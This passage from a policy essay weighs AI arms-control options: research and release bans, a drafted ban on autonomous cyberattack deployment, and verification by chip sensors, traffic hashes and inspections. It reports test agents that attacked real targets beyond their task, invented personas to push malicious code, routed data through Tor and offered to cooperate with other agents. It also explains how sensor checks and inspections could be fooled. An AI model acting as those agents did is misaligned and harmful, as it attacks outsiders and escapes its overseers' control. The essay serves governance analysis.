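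The United States also controlled the export of encryption as a munition until 1996. This precedent is closer because encryption is software, but it is discouraging. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released the encryption program PGP, and copies soon reached other countries despite the rules.

Biologists had more success with a voluntary pause. In July 1974 a group of them asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. The pause held for about seven months, until a conference at Asilomar, California, replaced it with guidelines that still ruled out the most dangerous experiments. But their field was fairly small, and few of them had investors waiting for a product.

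The draft concentrates on preventing new training because, in August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that running existing models would not obviously do much to advance superintelligence. That premise is now outdated. A year later, Anthropic estimated that Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's research and development. By Scher and colleagues' reasoning, an agreement signed now would also have to control what existing models do, which they expect to be harder and more intrusive.

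### Autonomous weapons

Talks on military AI have largely followed the older pattern of restricting use. Since 2014 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the parent treaty of the laser protocol, have discussed weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. Their review conference in November 2026 did not open treaty negotiations.

The experts in these talks agreed in a 2023 report that states must not use such a weapon if it cannot comply with the laws of war. They left development to national legal reviews, in which each government checks whether its own new weapons are lawful. The Red Cross, which wants stricter rules, recommended in 2021 prohibiting autonomous weapons "designed or used" to apply force against people. That would make a weapon's design part of the rule, as the laser protocol did. Because there have been no negotiations,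 states have not settled whether a treaty would cover development.

The HALO Act, an American bill, also focuses on use. It would require a clear chain of command for lethal strikes that use AI, and it also covers domestic mass surveillance (Office of Sen. Schiff, *Schiff Introduces Comprehensive Legislation to Enact Commonsense Guardrails*, 2026).

Autonomous weapons look more like landmines than blinding lasers in that armies want them. Where bans on use alone held, the parties could do without the weapons or feared that enemies would use them in return. When jamming cuts drones' radio links, armies on both sides have a strong reason to let the drones choose targets themselves.

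### Why some people want to limit research

AI capability rises with more computing power and better algorithms, so a rule that limits only one lets capability keep rising through the other. This is Scher and colleagues' main argument for Article VIII. They call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but think it necessary here. They worry about sudden jumps as well as steady progress. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold on its own. They also worry that an entirely different approach to AI might need few chips and so escape a rule based on computing power.

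Newer evidence strengthens the first part of the argument. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the recent growth in capability has come from algorithmic progress. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A rule that covered only models above that figure would have missed them. The July version of the FRONTIER Act partly avoids this problem because it covers any developer that has trained at least one model above that figure.

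Better algorithms could quickly undermine a limit on computing. The draft agreement lets people keep up to 16 H100s, a common AI chip, outside monitored sites. Running at half their top speed, 16 H100s would need roughly two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. If algorithms cut the computing needed threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, then after three years the same chips could achieve the same result in about a month. At the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), they would need less than four days.

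But a limit on computing would also slow the research. Kaplan calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. If a ban on large training runs cut algorithmic progress to a factor of 1.5 a year, the improvement that now takes three years would take about eight. Nobody has measured how much progress would slow, and much of the disagreement over restricting research depends on the answer. If it slowed a lot, limiting large training runs might be enough for a long time, without restricting research as well.

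The other part of the argument is that a finished model is hard to hold back. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards governments would have to monitor everything the system does. The releases of 2026 support their view. Anthropic's restriction lasted two months, and a group of outsiders claimed to have gained access within days of the limited release.

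The history of weapons supports this only in part. States can hold back a finished weapon for years. Germany did not use its tabun in battle, and the great powers kept gas in their depots throughout the Second World War, largely because they feared retaliation in kind. A company that releases a powerful model has less to fear, because a rival's release is ordinary competition.

Much of the lawful work that sped up American missile defence was development, and the ban on possessing sarin worked without a ban on research because a state still needed an illegal plant to make it. For AI, the closest equivalent to that plant is a large training run. These cases therefore support limiting development more strongly than limiting research. The case for limiting research too rests on how fast algorithms improve, and the weapons treaties offer no close parallel to that.

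### Why others would restrict only release

Research on general-purpose models may produce medicines, better software and other benefits nobody can foresee. A research ban would give up all of these, while a release ban needs to cover only models that fail a safety test. This is a strong argument against a broad research ban, but it also applies to release bans, because the public gets little benefit from a model that stays inside the company that made it.

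Safety research gives a more specific reason to be cautious about banning research. Work on making models safer often makes them more useful too. Researchers developed training from human feedback partly to make AI systems follow people's intentions, and it later helped make ChatGPT a successful product. Under Article VIII, officials would have to decide whether to permit the next such method before anyone knew how much it would raise capability. Some companies also hope to have AI systems do much of the safety research. Scher and colleagues answer that early systems may not be capable or trustworthy enough for this work. That is a good reason not to depend on the plan, but a weaker reason to ban the work.

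Governments have nearly always kept defensive research legal, but defensive research can be done under restrictions. Countries can still test gas masks under the limits and inspections of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and a similar rule for AI could allow tests of a model's hacking skills only under set precautions. Without such conditions, a government can call almost any research defensive, as the American biological projects of 2001 show.

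Openness matters too, because secrecy creates suspicion, as it did among the Soviet germ scientists. Article VIII would forbid publishing or teaching prohibited methods, so outside scientists would know less about what states were doing. Scher and colleagues accept that their monitoring system could help authoritarian governments, but think a race to superintelligence is more dangerous because it could leave one to ten people in control of the technology. Frontier companies already keep many of their methods secret, so a research ban would reduce openness less than it would have a decade ago.

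Enforcement is probably the most practical objection to a research ban. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, and that perhaps a few hundred people are critical to frontier work. They expect intelligence agencies to notice a large secret project, though they admit that a few people with ordinary computers might escape attention. But even a large project might go unnoticed, as Biopreparat largely did until a senior scientist defected. A secret AI project may be easier to detect than Biopreparat was, because it would need a lot of electricity and many specialised chips, unless better algorithms removed that need.

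A ban on public release is easy to check because anyone can see that a company has put a model on sale. But a company that uses a forbidden model only for its own research doesn't have to show it to anyone, and a release ban makes that model no easier for outsiders to find than a research ban would.

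## How could a ban on deploying an AI capability be written and checked?

A ban on deployment has to cover what a model does wherever it runs, because a ban on release misses internal use. Autonomous cyberattack is a good capability to try such a ban on, because tests for it exist and models have already broken into strangers' computers.

### Defining the forbidden act

The simplest definition bans running a model in order to attack other people's computers, but it fails because a model can attack someone when its operator had no such purpose. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, ran simulated hacking challenges 122 times with seven models. It had left internet access open and switched off the developers' hacking filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs targeted real people and organisations, in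 19 separate actions. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no real-world harm. As with the break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic, the purpose was testing, so the runs would not have broken a rule based on purpose. Such a rule would also be hard to enforce against real attackers, who can claim to be testing defences.

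Defining a ban by measured capability avoids the question of purpose. The rule could be that nobody may deploy a model that can take over a network by itself. AISI tests for this with a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes.

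A model's test result depends heavily on its token budget, the number of tokens it may use per attempt. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) compared ten models on 71 hacking tasks and found that all ten were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. AISI found that success on such tasks rises by about the same amount each time the budget doubles, so accurate measurement gets expensive, and a developer could keep a model under a legal threshold by testing it with a small budget. A large budget, however, can make a test too easy. AISI caps one set of shorter tasks at 2.5 million tokens because the newest models would otherwise succeed too often for the test to measure the limits of their ability.

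The simulated network also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a pass shows only that a model can take over a weakly defended network. A ban on deploying the models that pass would also stop people from using them for ordinary programming. Finke thinks limits based directly on capability may be possible, but notes that nobody has yet specified capability levels that hold up against people trying to evade them.

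Combining the two approaches works better. The rule can use a capability test to define which models it covers and the network owner's consent to define which acts it forbids, so that nobody has to judge intent. It still wouldn't cover a model just below the threshold, and a customer could lie about owning a network. Accidents would also count as violations, and AISI would have committed several in July. That seems acceptable, since other parties can treat an accident that the operator reports promptly as less serious than one it hides.

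### Permitted purposes and a small allowance

A rule on cyberattack could copy the chemical convention's list of permitted purposes and its one-tonne cap. The numbers here are illustrative.

1. The rule covers any model that, with its safeguards off and 100 million tokens per attempt, completes an agreed simulated network takeover at least once in ten attempts.
2. Nobody may let a covered model break into a computer unless the owner has agreed or a person has approved that particular target. The operator is responsible for what the model does, whatever the operator intended.
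3. Operators may switch off a covered model's hacking safeguards only to test it or to defend systems whose owners have agreed. They must do so at a declared site with live monitoring, and without internet access unless someone has justified it.
4. Each developer may use at most 100 billion tokens a month for testing with the safeguards off. Defensive work needs a licence that names the systems and sets its own limit.
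5. A party may leave after a year's notice.

The exception for approved targets exists because states will not give up hacking altogether. Domestic law already forbids nearly everyone else from hacking. The conditions on monitoring and internet access follow changes that AISI made or began after its incident.

Defensive use needs separate treatment because it has no natural limit. A test ends when the model has tried every task, but a model that keeps searching the world's software for flaws will nearly always find more. Companies would therefore press for generous licences, even though a model that has found a flaw is often close to being able to exploit it.

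An exemption for small users, like the one for laboratories in the Chemical Weapons Convention, would be riskier for AI because even one billion tokens would be enough for ten full attempts at the simulated takeover.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer declares a research cluster of 100 racks, each with 72 of Nvidia's recent chips. That cluster would have roughly 1 per cent of the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

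Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates the speed of Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights. In long agentic work, the model reads 128,000 tokens for every 1,000 it writes. Epoch AI's worldwide figure for such work comes to about 300 copies per rack, each writing 35 tokens a second. (A copy here means one running agent, and a rack can run many agents from a single set of weights.) Each copy therefore reads and writes about 390 million tokens a day, enough for nearly four takeover attempts.

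In the hacking tests that McFadyen and colleagues used, for example, each model got five attempts at each of 71 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and five attempts at the network takeover, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Testing one model this way takes up to 18.25 billion tokens.

| Quantity | Illustrative figure |
|---|---|
| Copies the cluster can run at once | about 30,000 |
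| Copies needed to finish one round of testing in a day | about 50 |
| Copies left over that day | about 29,950 |
| Takeover attempts those copies could make in a day | about 117,000 |
| The cluster's monthly capacity | about 350 trillion tokens |
| Monthly testing limit | 100 billion tokens, or 1,000 takeover attempts |

At Mythos Preview's success rate, three in ten of those attempts would succeed against the simulated network. Real networks have defenders, and an attacker has to get inside first, whereas the simulation starts with the attacker already inside. Even if only one in 10,000 attempts worked on real networks, the surplus would be enough to break into about a dozen a day. The copies might also help one another. In AISI's incident, one agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left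 behind.

These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much computing Mythos needs, and the cluster could run fewer copies of a larger model. The mix of tokens read and written matters even more, because writing is much slower. If every token in the test budgets were written, one round of testing would occupy about 6,000 copies for a day, which would still leave most of the cluster free. The whole cluster could then make only about 900 takeover attempts a day.

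The limit of 100 billion tokens would cut the surplus to at most 1,000 attempts a month. But a single rack could process that many tokens in less than a day, so nobody could enforce the limit by restricting chips. Inspectors would have to measure what the chips are used for, on machines that spend nearly all their time on lawful work.

The limit would also need constant revision, unlike the chemical convention's limits, because a gram of sarin is no deadlier than it was in 1993. An AI agent needs millions of tokens for a task that takes a person an hour and billions for one that takes a week, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. If each attempt at the 71 tasks needed two billion tokens, one round of testing would use seven months' allowance. But McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models need fewer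 tokens for the hacking tasks they can solve, so each generation could carry out more successful attacks within the same allowance.

### What outsiders could check

Declared sites are the easiest to check because inspectors can visit them. Large undeclared sites are hard to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that outsiders can find most facilities with the computing power of at least 10,000 H100 chips, mainly because satellites can see the cooling equipment. Smaller sites are harder to identify because they use the same kind of equipment as hospitals and hotels. If the owner is actively hiding a site, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out one with the power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They are more hopeful about tracking new chips, since one company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced ones.

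Sensors can partly show what a chip is doing. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) attached a probe to the power supply of one AI chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A program learned to recognise the declared work (running a small model or sitting idle) and raised an alarm at anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden among the declared work, typically within three seconds, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But a cheating operator could defeat the program by tampering with the samples that set its alarm level. When Kimpson added 18 short samples of training to the original 340, the program completely missed one kind of hidden training and gave no sign of failing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) applies a similar idea to a whole data centre, but uses simulated data for lack of real measurements.

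Both projects look for hidden training, but a rule on cyberattack covers what a running model does. A model's hardware probably draws much the same current whether the model is breaking into a server or repairing one. Inspectors under the US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles could tell a banned missile from a permitted one by measuring neutrons. AI has no equivalent test, as Fujimoto and Benz note in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

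Usage records come closest to the evidence needed to check the rule. Developers already keep them, and Anthropic found its three break-ins by reviewing its test runs. But a state checking a rival's companies would want proof that nobody had deleted incriminating records. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes tapping every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The taps would compute hashes of the traffic (short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the data) and send only the hashes to inspectors. The inspectors could later pick hashes at random and demand the matching data, which a secure facility would check without showing it to them. If 1 per cent of the records concealed attacks, 300 random checks would have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one of them.

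This approach suits cyberattack better than most capabilities because an attack on outsiders has to send data out of the building. Nobody has built the device yet, but Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration version in only a few months. Inspectors would also have to recognise an attack when they saw one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) discusses classifiers that would screen what running models do, much like companies' own safety filters. Testers switch such filters off, so tests would need a version that raises an alarm without blocking anything.

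Outside testers such as AISI already examine models by agreement with developers, but they see only the models they receive. Monitoring can also be slow. AISI's own agents misbehaved from 25 July, but its security team noticed only on 28 July, when one agent sent data through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff then stopped all the runs within about an hour.

People inside a company may notice things that instruments miss. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) judged that whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start with relatively little preparation. How well these programmes and interviews work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal or good at lying those people are. Baker and colleagues thought cheats could probably get round the technical methods until researchers made substantial progress,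 and the 2026 experiments have not changed that.

| Method | State in late 2026 | What it could show | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and public records | in use | large data centres | small or hidden sites |
| Outside testers | in use, by agreement | what a model can do | undisclosed models |
| Developers' usage records | in use, but outsiders can't confirm they are complete | what declared copies did | missing or false records |
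| Whistleblowing and interviews | possible now | violations that staff know about | loyal or frightened staff |
| Sensors on a chip's power supply | tested on one chip | hidden training | can't tell an attack from a repair |
| Hashes of a data centre's traffic | design only | whether records are complete | doesn't identify attacks |

### What a secret copy would defeat

A party that kept a secret copy of the weights could evade most of these checks. Kimi K2.6 takes up about 500 gigabytes and runs on one rack, which has the computing power of roughly 180 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a site with the computing power of 100 H100s fits inside a 12-metre shipping container and has no distinctive external features. Under the worked example's assumptions, one rack could run more than 1,000 takeover attempts a day. Inspectors at the declared sites would see nothing unusual, and the records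 there could be complete and accurate.

Tracking chips would not help much either, at least for chips that already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates that link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. They expect investigators could trace many of the rest, but about a million would remain unaccounted for, far more than the 72 the rack needs. Baker and colleagues limited their study to activities that use thousands of chips for months, so their methods don't cover a copy running on one rack. Lamberth and Scharre point out that running a trained model takes far less computing than training it, which makes training the best stage to control. A ban on deployment would instead apply at the stage that is harder to control.

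That leaves staff who talk, spies and the victims of attacks. A victim may discover a break-in but not who was behind it, especially when the attacker uses Tor and invented identities, as AISI's agent did. The rule would therefore need a sixth clause requiring developers to guard the weights and report any theft. This clause would help against thieves, but not against a government that made the copy itself.

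### How much notice to leave?

Parties must give three months' notice to withdraw from the biological convention, 90 days for the chemical convention, six months for the landmine convention and a year for the laser protocol. The ABM Treaty also required six months. Landmines and missile defences took about two more years to build, so the notice period was the smaller part of the warning. If a deployment ban let parties keep their trained models, the notice period would be nearly all the warning other parties got.

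Finke proposed that parties to an agreement limiting AI training, rather than deployment, give four months' notice before withdrawing. They must be able to leave in time to stay ahead if a state outside the agreement acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre to hold them. Finke based the period on one frontier facility that builders finished in about four months, although the fastest planned gigawatt-scale data centre would take 12. About seven in ten of the notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements were longer than four months.

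Finke's notice period for leaving is short so that parties can respond to a rival outside the agreement. Under a deployment ban, the same reasoning would let parties leave almost at once, because a rival that already had a trained model could put it to work within hours. That is far too little notice for the parties that stay, which need at least months to repair their systems. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, do not expect to finish replacing their own vulnerable cryptography before 2027.

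A year's notice seems the better choice, because the main danger is a sudden wave of attacks on unprepared networks. But a state may refuse to join if it couldn't respond quickly to a rival outside the agreement. One compromise would let a party suspend the rule immediately towards a state that had broken it, as the reservations to the Geneva Protocol allowed for gas. That would work only if the victim could prove who had attacked.

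Making deployment slower to resume would also give more warning. Finke mentions proposals under which the parties would hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and could stop it by withholding them. A state that wanted to leave would then need new hardware or a way around the lock. No such system is in operation, and great powers would probably be reluctant to let a rival hold a key to their data centres. Without such a system, a notice requirement restrains only parties that choose to follow it.

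### Would it last?

The rule does poorly on the conditions that seem to help a ban on use survive. One condition is that only senior commanders can order the use, and the rule clearly fails it because anyone with a copy of the weights and a rack of chips can start an attack. In AISI's tests, attacks happened without anyone ordering them. Lamberth and Scharre warn that states find it harder to keep rules they can break by accident, and 10 runs in 122 is a high accident rate. The rule also needs broad exceptions for testing and defence, which would give violators plausible excuses.

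It is less clear whether states can do without autonomous attack. They could still hack with a person choosing each target, but they would lose scale, and the worked example suggests how much that could be worth. A ban would also come late, because companies and governments already use covered models to look for flaws.

Fear of retaliation might restrain states, since their own networks are vulnerable too, but only if victims can identify the attacker. No government has proposed to its rivals that both sides formally accept such a rule.

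Inspection is the rule's strongest point, though only at declared sites. A few companies hold the weights at those sites, keep records and could let outsiders check them, so a government could impose most of this rule on its own developers without waiting for better sensors. Rival governments would have much less reason to trust one another's compliance, because none could show it had no secret copy of the weights.
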